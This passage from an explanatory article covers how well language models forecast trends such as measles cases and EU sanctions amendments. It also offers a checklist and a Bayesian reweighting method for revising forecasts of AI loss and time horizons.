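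The pattern also appeared in data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues had chosen those series because their trends broke. The measles data are a fairer test because they cover all 1,339 usable combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The second correlation is uncertain (95 per cent interval −0.69 to −0.03), and influenza showed no such reversal. The score also measures errors in raw units, so a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many good forecasts. Scoring the logarithms would give those overestimates less weight.

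A yes-or-no question can hide the problem completely. In a set of forecasts about a simulated strategy game, more capable models did worse on the full distribution at the longest range (−0.42) but better on matching yes-or-no questions (+0.45). A forecaster who asks a language model a yes-or-no question such as "Will loss be below 0.70?" should therefore also ask for the full distribution. The risk is probably greater for time horizons, which grow exponentially, than for loss, which has moved by less than a quarter since GPT-3.5.

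Telling a model what the numbers represent fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes a similar failure by an AI agent that had full context. The European Union had amended its sanctions on Iran every two or three months in 2025, and the agent gave a 95 per cent chance of another amendment by the end of the year. None came, because a comprehensive package in September had met the deadline that drove the earlier amendments. The agent mentioned this in its own notes. FutureSearch picked its examples from failures, so they don't show how common the error is.

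### A checklist, and when to revise

1. Fix the measure, the date and the threshold before looking at the trend.
2. Plot the quantity against its main input as well as against time.
3. Count the trend's age from its last break.
4. Find out what drives the trend and what would end it, including a decision to stop.
5. Write down several futures and the growth in inputs that each one needs.
6. Count indicators with a common cause once.
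7. Give a full range as well as a probability.
8. Change each assumption in turn, and report the one that matters most.

Each new measurement should then change the weights in proportion to how likely it was under each future. If the errors follow a bell curve, that means multiplying each weight by e^(−z²/2), where z is the gap between the measured and predicted values in standard errors, and rescaling the weights to add up to 100 per cent. For the end of June 2027, the predicted losses are about 0.67, 0.71 and 0.75 in the fast, ordinary and slow futures. If OpenAI reports 0.67, the weights move from 25, 50 and 25 per cent to 43, 50 and 7. If it reports 0.71, they hardly change, moving to 17, 62 and 20.

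This rule guards against overreacting to a single result. In early 2026 a forecaster predicted a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. About a month later, the forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But by November the best models had reached 27 hours, so the original median was quite good.

The forecaster should write new futures, rather than just reweight the existing ones, if a result falls outside the range of all of them, such as a loss below 0.59 by June 2027. The same applies if OpenAI changes its test files or tokenizer, if compute growth clearly leaves its assumed path, or if the laboratories agree on a limit.
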